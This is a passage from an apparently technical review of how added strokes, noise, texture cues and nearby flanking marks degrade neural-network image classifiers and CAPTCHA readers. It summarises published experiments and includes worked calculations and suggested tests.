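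The network had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on 90,000 characters with the same type of clutter, while the people had no special practice. People had as much time as they wanted, though, and spent about two seconds on each character. The experiment shows that a network can learn to ignore the type of arcs it trained on, but not how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

Locating the letters remained the difficult step until networks could do both steps at once. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on whole pictures of house numbers, and later on distorted words from Google's reCAPTCHA. The network computes one shared set of features from the picture and uses it to predict the length L of the text and each character separately:

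P(text s₁…sₙ | picture) = P(L = n | picture) × P(s₁ | picture) × … × P(sₙ | picture)

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to transcribe text without being given the letters' positions. After training on millions of examples, it correctly transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 test pictures from the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text, with any answer containing a wrong letter counted as wrong. They suggest that the early layers learned to separate the letters and the later ones to recognise them. On house numbers, deeper networks did better, and shallow ones didn't match them even when made larger.

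According to Xu, Yan and colleagues, Google reported in 2014 that people read only 33% of its most distorted text correctly, while the program read 99.8%. Text that hard for people is no use for telling them from programs, and Google retired the text version of reCAPTCHA in 2018. Goodfellow and colleagues don't separate the effects of lines, warping and touching letters, so their result shows only that a network can learn to handle the combination, given enough examples. A later model, the recursive cortical network, learned to read CAPTCHAs from far fewer examples.

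### Current models on crossed and overlapping text

Vision-language models learn from captioned web images rather than one CAPTCHA system. Their results depend on the type of clutter and the age of the model. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025) reports the share of text CAPTCHAs that GPT-4o and a Gemini model solved when answering directly and when reasoning first.

| Text CAPTCHA | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, reasoning | Gemini, direct | Gemini, reasoning |
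|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 77% | 90% | 73% | 83% |
| Overlapping | 67% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Noise | 70% | 73% | 73% | 67% |
| Noise and overlapping | 37% | 50% | 23% | 43% |

Overlap or noise alone lowered GPT-4o's direct score by 10 points or less, but together they lowered it by 40. If their effects had been independent, GPT-4o would have solved about 61% of the puzzles with both, not 37%. The scores are all multiples of about 3.3%, which suggests roughly 30 puzzles per type, so each figure could easily be off by 15 points. The gap between the simplest and the hardest puzzles is too large to be due to chance.

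*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested vision-language models on text that was cut apart or overlaid but still easy for people to read. The models were nearly perfect on clean text in both Chinese characters and alphabetic scripts, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the altered text, and they often returned unrelated words. *MCA-Bench* (2025) likewise found that reading distorted text exposed pretrained models' weaknesses in recognising individual characters.

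However, *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude show little sign of struggling with text CAPTCHAs, and illustrates this with distorted text that they read correctly. An illustration is weaker evidence than an error rate, but the models had also improved since GPT-4o.

Broad CAPTCHA benchmarks provide less evidence about the effect of added lines than their headline results suggest. In *CAPTURE*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) collected 61,464 puzzles from 31 companies and concluded that current models performed poorly. Only 4,917, or 8%, were text puzzles. The rest involved picking out pictures, playing small games or moving pieces around the screen.

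Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 18 kinds of puzzle, none of which required reading text. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly required recognising something, but often failed when they had to mark an exact point, click things in order or count objects in clutter. When Wang and colleagues redesigned one animal-picking puzzle to require precise location and counting, the success rate fell from over 95% to zero. Locating things remains harder than recognising them, as in the 2005 experiments on letters.

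None of these studies varies the amount of added lines while keeping the text and everything else fixed. The best controlled evidence on current models comes from the test with outlined and shaded phrases described earlier, but it doesn't show how those models would handle a simple line through a word.

### Which strokes defeat recognition

Added strokes do the most harm when they could pass for part of the target. In the 2005 letter experiment, thick arcs in the colour of the letters raised the error rate to 34.04% at the highest density. Equally thick arcs in the background colour, which removed pieces of the letters, raised it only to 1.16%. Chellapilla and colleagues attribute the high error rate to the letter disappearing into the arcs around it. Thickness matters too, since thin letter-coloured arcs gave an error rate of only 3.07%. But thick arcs are both more like the main strokes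 of a letter and more destructive, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. The "digit debris" mentioned earlier is a more direct way to add strokes that look like the target's.

Whether the added lines touch the target matters at least as much. Thick letter-coloured arcs that didn't cross the letter left the error rate at 0.30%, less than a hundredth of the rate for arcs that did. Each picture had one letter near the centre, so the network didn't have to work out which strokes belonged together. When there are several letters, an arc that joins two of them makes them harder to separate. Strokes that don't touch the target can still interfere as flankers.

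Training can cancel much of this harm. Mu and Gilmer's plain network misread 8.21% of digits when one unfamiliar zigzag was added. Chellapilla and colleagues' network misread only 3.07% of letters with 13 thin arcs of a familiar kind, though it had to choose among 31 characters instead of ten digits. The pictures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but training on the zigzag had the same effect within a single experiment. Training can't restore a letter that the strokes have erased. A network may still beat people on such pictures by using faint remains of the letter, but this is weak evidence of robustness if people can't check the answer.

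Lines that would otherwise be harmless can change a classifier's answer when a program searches for where to put them. In their last experiment, Khachaturov and colleagues had a program place lines around, not on, a paper cup that YOLOv8n-cls had labelled a beer glass with 87% confidence. Four people then copied the lines with black tape, some of them quite inaccurately, and every copy changed the network's label, usually to "bucket" or "paintbrush". The experiment used a single cup and a small classifier with ordinary training. Neither Khachaturov and colleagues nor Nara and Matsui tested their lines on a network trained on many random lines, so it is still unknown whether such a network would resist lines placed this way.

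## Checking whether unfamiliar patterns trigger local features

Adding a random zigzag to images lowered the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's plain network by about seven points. Several faults could cause this loss, and each needs a different fix. Later layers may treat the early filters' response to an added line as evidence for a class. A network may also fit the exact statistics of its training pictures so closely that any new pattern disrupts its predictions, even one that doesn't look like an object.

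### Why a line moves a detector further than noise

The simplest detector multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, which gives a score w·x. If someone adds a change d to the picture, the score moves by

w·(x + d) − w·x = w·d = |w| |d| cos θ

Here |w| and |d| are lengths, each the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The factor cos θ is the cosine similarity, which CLIP also uses. It is 1 when the change has the same pattern as the weights and 0 when the two are unrelated.

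Suppose the change is random noise, independent across pixels, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The variances of the products add up to s²|w|², so the score moves up or down by a random amount of typical size s|w|. A stroke instead moves the score by w·d every time.

On a 28 by 28 pixel image, noise with s = 0.3 has a length of about 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which is larger than the length of a white 40-pixel stroke on a black background, √40 or about 6.3. But the stroke has a much larger effect on a detector of length 1 whose weights match it. The stroke moves the detector's score by 6.3, about 21 times as much as the noise, which moves it by about 0.3. The noise has less effect because it points in a random direction in 784 dimensions, so only about 1/28 of its length falls along any one detector.

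This example flatters the stroke, because a network is unlikely to have a detector that matches a stray line across the whole picture. A more realistic detector is a filter that covers five pixels in a row, each with weight 1/√5, followed by max pooling over all positions. Where the filter lies along a straight part of the stroke, it gives 5/√5, or about 2.2. Noise still moves each position by only about 0.3, but max pooling keeps the largest of 784 random values. For any positive number t,

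exp(t·E[max]) ≤ E[exp(t·max)] ≤ n·exp(t²s²/2)

where E means the expected value and n is the number of positions. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives

E[max] ≤ s√(2 ln n) = 0.3 × √(2 ln 784) ≈ 1.1

The bound holds even though neighbouring filter positions overlap. The stroke still gives a larger response, but only by a factor of about 2, down from 21. At s = 0.6 the bound reaches 2.2, so strong noise can activate this filter about as strongly as a real line does.

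The filter also responds less to a broken line. If every other pixel of the stroke is missing, the filter covers at most three white pixels and gives 3/√5, or about 1.3. That may partly explain why Mu and Gilmer's dotted line did less harm than their zigzag.

### What the linear picture leaves out

Random noise harms many networks more than these sums predict. One reason is that most networks set negative filter outputs to zero. Only the positive half of the noise then remains, so it no longer averages out and has a mean of s/√(2π), or 0.12 at s = 0.3. This small shift matters if a network averages the responses over the whole picture, as ResNet-50 does before its final layer. The 40-pixel stroke adds 40 × √5, or about 89, to the sum of the responses, which is 0.11 per position, so the noise and the stroke move the average by nearly the same amount.

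A network can suppress a filter's response to noise by subtracting a constant before setting negative values to zero. Subtracting 0.6 lowers the average noise response from 0.12 to about 0.003, while a stroke made of two straight runs of 20 pixels keeps about two thirds of its response. Training encourages the network to learn such a constant only if the training pictures are noisy. This would help explain why networks easily learn to handle the kind of noise they are trained on.

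Clipping adds another shift, because it brightens a black background. When s = 0.3, a filter with only positive weights then outputs about 0.27 more at every position. An edge filter whose weights add up to zero cancels this increase.

The linear calculation shows that a stroke can reliably activate a filter, but it doesn't show which class's score will rise as a result. The stroke can also raise the score of the correct class, and later layers can discount a response that doesn't fit the rest of the image. The classifier gives a wrong answer only if later layers let the response push a wrong class's score above the correct one's.

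Dai and Gifford (2021) give another reason for caution in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*. They note that an earlier argument blaming long sums of products like w·x for networks' sensitivity to searched noise was informal, and that later work found such sums neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the errors.

They also prove that small changes to an image can alter any classifier's answers. For 28 by 28 greyscale images, their theorem implies that if a class contains no more than half of all possible images, changing at most 44 pixels is enough to move at least 97% of its images into another class. That is about the size of the stroke above. The theorem offers little help in predicting how often a random line on a digit causes an error, because nearly all possible images look like static and the theorem also covers human readers.

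### Stored averages that no longer fit

Batch normalisation, as noted earlier, rescales each feature with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ stored from the training pictures. On similar pictures, the output has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the later layers have learned their weights for inputs on that scale. If noise changes the feature's mean to μ' and its standard deviation to σ', the output instead has

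mean (μ' − μ)/σ and standard deviation σ'/σ

For example, suppose the stored mean is 0.10 and the stored standard deviation is 0.30. If noise adds 0.12 to the mean, as in the calculation above, and raises the standard deviation to 0.36, the output has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The next layer then receives shifted inputs even where the picture contains only background.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, checked whether noise changes a layer's means and variances more than a change of subject does. They compared batches of clean photographs and batches with Gaussian noise at a randomly chosen layer of ResNet-50. Two clean batches of different photographs gave very similar values, and so did two noisy batches. A clean and a noisy batch differed more, even when they contained the same photographs. In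 a second check, the features of clean and noisy copies grew less alike as the noise got stronger.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, related the size of the shift to the number of errors. For one feature with a bell-shaped spread of values, the distance between clean and altered statistics is

W² = (μ' − μ)² + (σ' − σ)²

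Schneider and colleagues averaged a normalised distance of this kind over all of ResNet-50's layers, for every alteration and severity in ImageNet-C. Larger distances went with more errors. A straight line fitted to one type of alteration predicted accuracy for that type to within one or two percentage points on average, but was typically off by 5 to 15 points for other types in the same family, so the same distance went with more errors under some alterations than under others. The distance was largest in the early and late layers that shrink the feature maps.

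This correlation doesn't prove that the stale averages cause the errors, since strong noise also destroys detail in the picture. Networks without stored averages provide better evidence. Schneider and colleagues compared ordinary networks with versions that use group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each picture, and with versions that need no normalisation because they use an initialisation method called Fixup. The figures are mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

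| Network | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3% | 65.4% | 67.6% |

Removing the stored averages helped every time, but by less than five points. Most of the loss remained, so stale averages are only part of the cause. Recomputing the averages on the altered pictures, which can be done for networks already in use, helps more than replacing the layers. It brought no clear gain to a large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, which suggests that very broad training can make the stored averages fit altered pictures too. Networks that use only layer normalisation, as most vision transformers do, can't have this problem.

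### Sensitivity to particular frequencies

A picture can also differ from the training pictures in its mix of coarse and fine detail. The Fourier transform expresses a picture as a sum of waves, where low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies represent fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency, so the noise stands out most at high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

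Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested networks with one wave at a time:

x' = x + r·v·U

The test adds rvU to an image, where U is a single wave pattern with norm 1, v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Repeating the test for every wave gives a map of the network's error rate by frequency. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.

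A single wave is a fixed pattern, like a stroke, so it can reduce accuracy far more than random noise with the same L2 norm. Certain waves with a norm of 24 reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. Random noise with that norm has a standard deviation of at most about 0.11.

Yin and colleagues then trained networks on noisy pictures, or passed all pictures through a filter that keeps only low or only high frequencies. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs. For altered photographs, the accuracy is averaged over five severities.

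| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2% | 44.9% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 69.6% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| Only low frequencies kept | 70.8% | 49.0% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| Only high frequencies kept | 75.0% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 49.1% |

The pattern fits the frequency account. A network that depends more on low frequencies handles noise better but fog and low contrast worse, and a network restricted to high frequencies does the reverse. Yin and colleagues conclude that training on noise makes a network rely more on low frequencies. Noise training helped much more than the low-pass filter did, though, so the network must have learned something about noise besides ignoring fine detail.

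Yin and colleagues themselves report a more serious counterexample to the idea that only frequency content matters. They made random noise with the same energy at each frequency as simulated fog and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it, which should have improved its accuracy on fog if the idea were right. Its accuracy fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. They suspect that networks learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs carry less of their information at high frequencies.

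Another reason may be that a pattern depends on how its waves line up as well as on how much energy it has at each frequency. Randomly shifting the waves that make up a drawn line turns it into something like static with exactly the same energy at each frequency, and the five-pixel filter would then respond much less. A thin straight line also isn't purely high-frequency or low-frequency. A horizontal one has equal energy at every vertical frequency and doesn't vary from left to right. The frequency account is therefore a good guide to noise and blur but a poor guide to strokes.

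Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured how much a small change at each frequency alters a model's output. They found that each model is consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A tester should therefore measure each model's sensitivity instead of assuming that it is weak at high frequencies.

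### Texture bias and bags of local features

Texture bias is a tendency to classify by surface pattern instead of outline. If a network mostly recognises an elephant by its skin, noise that covers the skin should confuse it even when the outline is still clear. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of this idea.

The first test pictures each contained only one kind of cue. The networks recognised nearly all ordinary object photographs and close-ups of textures, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings of edges. This could mean that the networks had learned little about shape, or only that they had never seen silhouettes or line drawings before.

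Geirhos and colleagues therefore combined two cues in one picture. They used a program that keeps the layout of one photograph while copying the surface statistics of another, for example to give a cat the skin of an elephant. From 160 object photographs and 48 textures, they made 1,280 such pictures. Ten people and several networks each assigned every picture to one of 16 categories, with no instruction to prefer shape or texture. The shape bias is

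shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape counts answers that match the shape and n_texture counts answers that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how far a classifier can get with local evidence alone. Their BagNets are altered ResNet-50s that score each small square of the picture separately and average the scores:

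score of class k = average over all squares p of w_k · f(x_p)

Here f(x_p) is a list of 2,048 features computed from the square p, and w_k contains the weights for class k. A square's position makes no difference. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

Some of the BagNets' errors show how local patterns mislead this kind of classifier. Pieces of green cucumber counted as evidence for a Granny Smith apple, and letters in a photograph of a miniskirt led to the label "book jacket". VGG-16 misclassified the same photographs, and the largest BagNet's class scores had a correlation of 0.88 with VGG-16's.

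Geirhos and colleagues then built Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicates the class. The table shows how often the correct label was among the five highest-scoring ones for networks trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

| Network | Widest area each feature covers | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
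| ResNet-50 | most or all of the picture | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small squares of ordinary ImageNet photographs are nearly enough to classify them, so training on these photographs does little to teach a network outlines. After training on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Texture bias therefore comes at least partly from the training pictures.

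Training ResNet-50 on both the original and repainted versions of ImageNet also lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%, although neither version contained the corruptions used in the test. Geirhos and colleagues credit the network's stronger shape bias, because noise spoils textures more easily than outlines. But the improvement could also come from the variety of the repainted pictures, which expose the network to thousands of unusual surfaces. Later work found that such training may improve robustness whether or not shape bias increases.

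Averaging also limits what a small mark can do. If a classifier averages the scores of every 33-by-33 square in a picture 224 pixels wide and high, a mark 10 pixels across touches 42 × 42 of the 192 × 192 squares, or about 5%. To change the answer, the mark has to shift the scores in those squares by about 20 times the classifier's average lead for the correct class. Several scattered marks or one long line would touch more squares, so each score would need to shift less. This may be one reason why the curve searches described earlier succeeded far more often with three curves than with one.

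### The challenge to texture bias

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test with conflicting cues favoured texture for networks and shape for people. The copied textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence received more evidence for the texture. People answered by clicking on icons showing each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

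Burgert and colleagues also separate preference from reliance. A network may choose texture when two cues disagree and still depend on shape in ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories:

- To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into a grid of 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 tiles and shuffled the tiles.
- To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that mostly keeps edges.
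- To remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

Twenty people saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Reader | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
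| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Smoothing the texture reduced ResNet-50's performance far less than shuffling small tiles. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of object parts, and that better training can reduce this reliance. The CLIP transformer performed closest to people on all four changes.

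The fine shuffle weakens this conclusion because it creates false edges wherever unrelated tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues list such artefacts among the limits of their method. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the tiles of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 3% of 33-by-33 squares avoid a seam, compared with about 44% for a 3 by 3 grid. Even a BagNet, which ignores where the tiles are, could fail on the fine shuffle because nearly every square contains an unfamiliar edge. The drop to 27.6% may therefore partly reflect how badly the network handles added lines.

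Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise a different objection: the shuffle may simply remove more useful information than the smoothing. They replaced the shuffle with a smooth warping of the picture, weakened texture with Gaussian blur, and compared the two at matching levels of damage. Their measure of damage uses simple features that don't come from any of the networks under test:

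damage = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

J is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which again suggests that they rely on texture.

Blur also removes outlines, which weakens that result. Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur kept 66% of the shape information, while their edge-keeping filter kept 80%. Jiang and colleagues also computed J_clean on the same 800 photographs they had used to fit their measure, so it probably overstates how well the simple features separate clean pictures. They limit their conclusions to the alterations, models, pictures and features they used.

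The original shape-bias scores now look less reliable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original pictures. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Shape bias is a ratio, so it also doesn't measure how often a network recognises anything. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

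Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer pictures and scored networks over all 1,000 ImageNet labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old pictures to 0.49 on the new ones, which means almost no preference. But they chose ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that people recognise by texture, so the near-even result partly reflects that choice.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original. Ordinary ImageNet training lets a network classify most photographs from small local features, and disturbing those features reduces an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy much more than people's. It is unclear whether textures or short pieces of contour matter more, and how much a convolutional network relies on either depends on its training. This uncertainty matters little for added strokes, because a stroke consists of short edges and corners, which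 are local features under either account.

### Tests for this cause

A tester can compare a classifier's accuracy on two kinds of noise with the same standard deviation. On a mid-grey picture, salt-and-pepper noise that replaces 16% of the pixels has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √0.16 = 0.2, the same as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2. A linear detector that covers many pixels responds almost equally to both. If accuracy differs widely, the network is reacting to the exact distribution of the noise. Training on one kind and testing on the other makes the difference clearer. For example, a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored near chance on uniform noise.

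If accuracy barely falls when a tester shuffles large tiles of an image, the network can work from local evidence without the overall arrangement. As a control, the tester can leave the tiles in place and draw thin lines where the seams would be. If the lines alone produce most of the loss seen with shuffling, the added edges are its main cause.

Brendel and Bethge's version avoids visible seams by generating a new picture with the same texture statistics as the original but a scrambled layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these pictures, many of which people found hard to recognize. The method doesn't work well on ResNets, and nobody fully understands why.

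Researchers have tested whether distant parts of a picture affect the score independently. They blanked out squares one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the single effects with the joint effect. For VGG-16 the two were closely related when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks combined distant parts more. The same check works with strokes. If three strokes together lower the correct class's score by about the sum of what each does alone, the network is adding up local evidence from each stroke independently.

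**Filtering frequencies.** A tester can filter random noise to keep only low or only high frequencies, then add it to the pictures. Each version is rescaled to the same length so that differences in strength aren't mistaken for effects of frequency. Yin and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with noise of length 8. Under noise limited to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the networks trained on random or searched noise. Under high-frequency noise, those two networks did far better than the ordinary one.

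**Comparing layer statistics.** For each feature, a tester records the mean and standard deviation of its activation on clean pictures and on altered copies, then computes the distance W² given above. The comparison needs a baseline, such as the distance between two batches of different clean pictures. In a network with batch normalisation, a distance well above the baseline suggests that the stored averages don't fit the altered pictures. In other networks, it shows which layers the alteration changes most, but not whether those changes cause the errors.

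To test whether the shape of a stroke matters, a tester can move its pixels to random positions on the background. The scattered version has the same brightness, number of changed pixels and length of 6.3. With 40 scattered pixels on a 28 by 28 picture, the five-pixel filter usually covers two or three at its best position and outputs 0.9 to 1.3, compared with 2.2 for the intact stroke. If the intact stroke causes many more errors than the scattered pixels, the network is responding to the line itself. If both cause about as many errors, the added brightness or the changed statistics are the more likely cause.

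## Checking whether nearby marks are pooled with the target

A mark can cause errors even if no detector responds to it as part of a wrong class. Networks merge features from neighbouring places, so the merged value may no longer reflect the target even when every target pixel is intact. Flankers isolate this problem best because they neither cover nor touch the target.

Nearby marks can lower accuracy considerably. The network in *Deformable Classifiers* learned from 1,000 clean digits and classified about 98% of clean test digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.82% with parts of other digits on both sides of the target, and to 88.59% with small fragments of digits scattered around it.

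### Crowding in people

People have a similar problem, mostly away from the centre of gaze. Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, showed people three letters in a row for 150 milliseconds, 5 or 10 degrees from the point they were looking at, and asked them to name the middle letter. A computer varied the spacing until it found the distance between letter centres at which the observer was right 70% of the time. This crowding distance s grows in a straight line with the distance φ from the centre of gaze:

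s = b × φ + c

Here b is a slope and c is a small constant. This rule, Bouma's law, explained 82% of the variance in the logarithms of the measured distances. To the right of the centre of gaze, b was about 0.24 after a correction that makes studies comparable, so letters 10 degrees away need a spacing of at least 2.4 degrees.

Many papers give the simpler rule that flankers stop interfering when their distance from the target reaches half the target's distance from the centre of gaze. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* warns against reading that rule as an exact law. Part of the difference probably comes from how the crowding distance is defined, since people still make many mistakes at that distance.

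Crowding also grows with the number of flankers and their similarity to the target. Black letters crowd a black letter strongly, while white letters or filled black circles crowd it less. Letter size has little effect on crowding.

When Kurzawski and colleagues tested another 100 people without tracking their eyes, b at 5 degrees was 0.12 instead of 0.20, apparently because some people glanced towards the letters. People who are allowed to look straight at a digit experience very little crowding. An ordinary classifier has no centre of gaze and processes the whole picture at one resolution, so a fair comparison with people has to state where they were looking.

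### Digits with neighbours

Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise the even MNIST digits, each shown alone at various positions along a horizontal line. They then tested the networks with one or two flankers beside the digit. The flankers were odd MNIST digits, handwritten characters from Omniglot, or letters in many typefaces from notMNIST.

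Three of the networks had the same 5-by-5 filters and 3-by-3 max pooling but shrank their feature maps at different rates.

| Pooling scheme | Width of the map, from input to last layer |
|---|---|
| No total pooling | 60, 54, 48, 42 |
| Progressive | 60, 27, 11, 1 |
| At the end | 60, 54, 48, 1 |

A fourth network sampled the centre of the picture more finely than the edges, roughly as the eye does. It took 11 square crops around the centre, from 60 to 1,920 pixels wide, and shrank each to 60 by 60.

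All the networks trained on isolated digits did worse with flankers, and closer flankers did more harm. Two flankers did at least as much harm as one. In the three plain networks, the digit's position in the picture made no difference except near the borders.

Volokitin and colleagues also report that pooling early across the 11 crops increases crowding. The fourth network did worse when it kept only the largest response over all the crops after the first layer than when it kept the crops separate until the end. But among the plain networks, more spatial pooling generally improved accuracy. The one that never pooled over the whole map did worst even on digits without flankers, probably because pooling helps a network recognise a digit anywhere in the picture.

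The fourth network could recognise digits amid much richer clutter, in photographs of places, but only if the digits were near the centre of the picture and the network's finest crops were allowed to dominate. The plain network failed this test.

The small size of the digits limits what the plain networks can show about pooling. The pictures were 1,920 pixels wide and the digits 120, so once the pictures were shrunk to 60 pixels, each digit was less than four pixels wide. A flanker next to a digit fell within the same 5-by-5 filter, so the two were mixed before any pooling.

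### How pooling loses an edge

The table below uses invented numbers to show an eight-position row of a feature map from a filter that responds to vertical edges. The target may have an edge at position 3, with a response of 0.6, and a flanker adds an edge with a response of 0.9. Pooling reduces positions 1–4 to one value and positions 5–8 to another.

| Target's edge | Flanker | Largest value in each half | Average in each half |
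|---|---|---|---|
| present | none | 0.6, 0 | 0.15, 0 |
| absent | none | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| present | at position 4 | 0.9, 0 | 0.375, 0 |
| absent | at position 4 | 0.9, 0 | 0.225, 0 |
| present | at position 7 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.15, 0.225 |
| absent | at position 7 | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.225 |

With the flanker at position 4, max pooling gives 0.9 whether or not the target has an edge, and no later layer can recover the difference from this value. Average pooling keeps a difference of 0.15, but a stronger flanker would produce the same change as the target's edge, so the network can't distinguish the two. Moving the flanker to position 7 prevents this mixing until a later layer pools the two halves together.

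The example also explains why a flanker's similarity to the target matters. A network pools each filter's map separately, so a flanker made of horizontal edges would not affect this map. A flanker with the same kinds of edges as the target interferes with the maps used to recognize the target.

Odd digits did slightly more harm than Omniglot characters in the 2017 experiment, as this account predicts. But notMNIST letters did the most harm, although they look least like handwritten digits. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the amount of edge and brightness, since about 40% of the pixels in notMNIST pictures are white, compared with about 20% in the other two collections.

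Both factors can work together. As a rough model, interference is the number of edges in the flanker times the share that activate filters useful for the target. A digit with 10 edges, 40% of which activate such filters, gives 4; an Omniglot character with 10 edges and 30% gives 3; and a typeface letter with 25 edges and 20% gives 5. These numbers are also invented, but they reproduce the order that Volokitin and colleagues found. To measure the effect of similarity alone, a tester must give all flankers the same number of white pixels and about the same total edge length.

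### Training with flankers

Volokitin and colleagues trained networks on even digits flanked by two identical odd digits, one 120 pixels to each side. When the test used the same spacing, the networks recognised flanked digits better than isolated ones at every position. When the flankers were 240 pixels away, accuracy dropped below the level for isolated digits. The improvement at 120 pixels is an exception to the statement in their summary that adding flankers to the training pictures does not improve performance under crowding.

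The two statements are consistent if the networks had learned to ignore strokes only at one particular distance from the target. Flankers at 240 pixels would then have been as unfamiliar as any other new perturbation. Volokitin and colleagues infer that a network would have to be trained on every possible arrangement of flankers, which is infeasible. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the training pictures had only one spacing. Networks trained on a wide range of spacings might cope with those in between.

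### Larger networks crowd differently from people

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi argued in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) that the 2017 networks were too small to show much, and that finer sampling of the centre could have produced part of the effect. They trained larger networks on eight letters, each shown alone at a fixed place in a picture 224 pixels wide, and added flankers 25 to 45 pixels away.

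SimpleNet, a variant of AlexNet, identified 96.97% of isolated letters but no more than 35% with a single flanker. Moving the flanker farther away hardly helped. Lonnqvist and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that it would have to be 218 pixels away, almost the width of the picture, to leave accuracy unaffected. DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, was far more robust. It identified 96.11% of isolated letters, and with one flanker it averaged 95.31% when the flanker was in the upper half and 89.47% when it was in the lower half.

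The networks did not show other signs of human crowding. A white letter beside a black target impaired recognition about as much as another black letter did, and the effect of letter size varied between networks with no clear pattern. People often report a flanker instead of the target, but these networks chose the flanker's letter only 0.0125 percentage points more often than any other wrong letter. This fits a merging of the letters' features better than confusion between two recognised letters. However, the target always appeared in the same place during training, so the networks probably learned to recognise letters only there.

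The 2017 test could not have detected such mix-ups, because its flankers were odd digits or characters from other collections and the networks could only answer with even digits.

### When more flankers help

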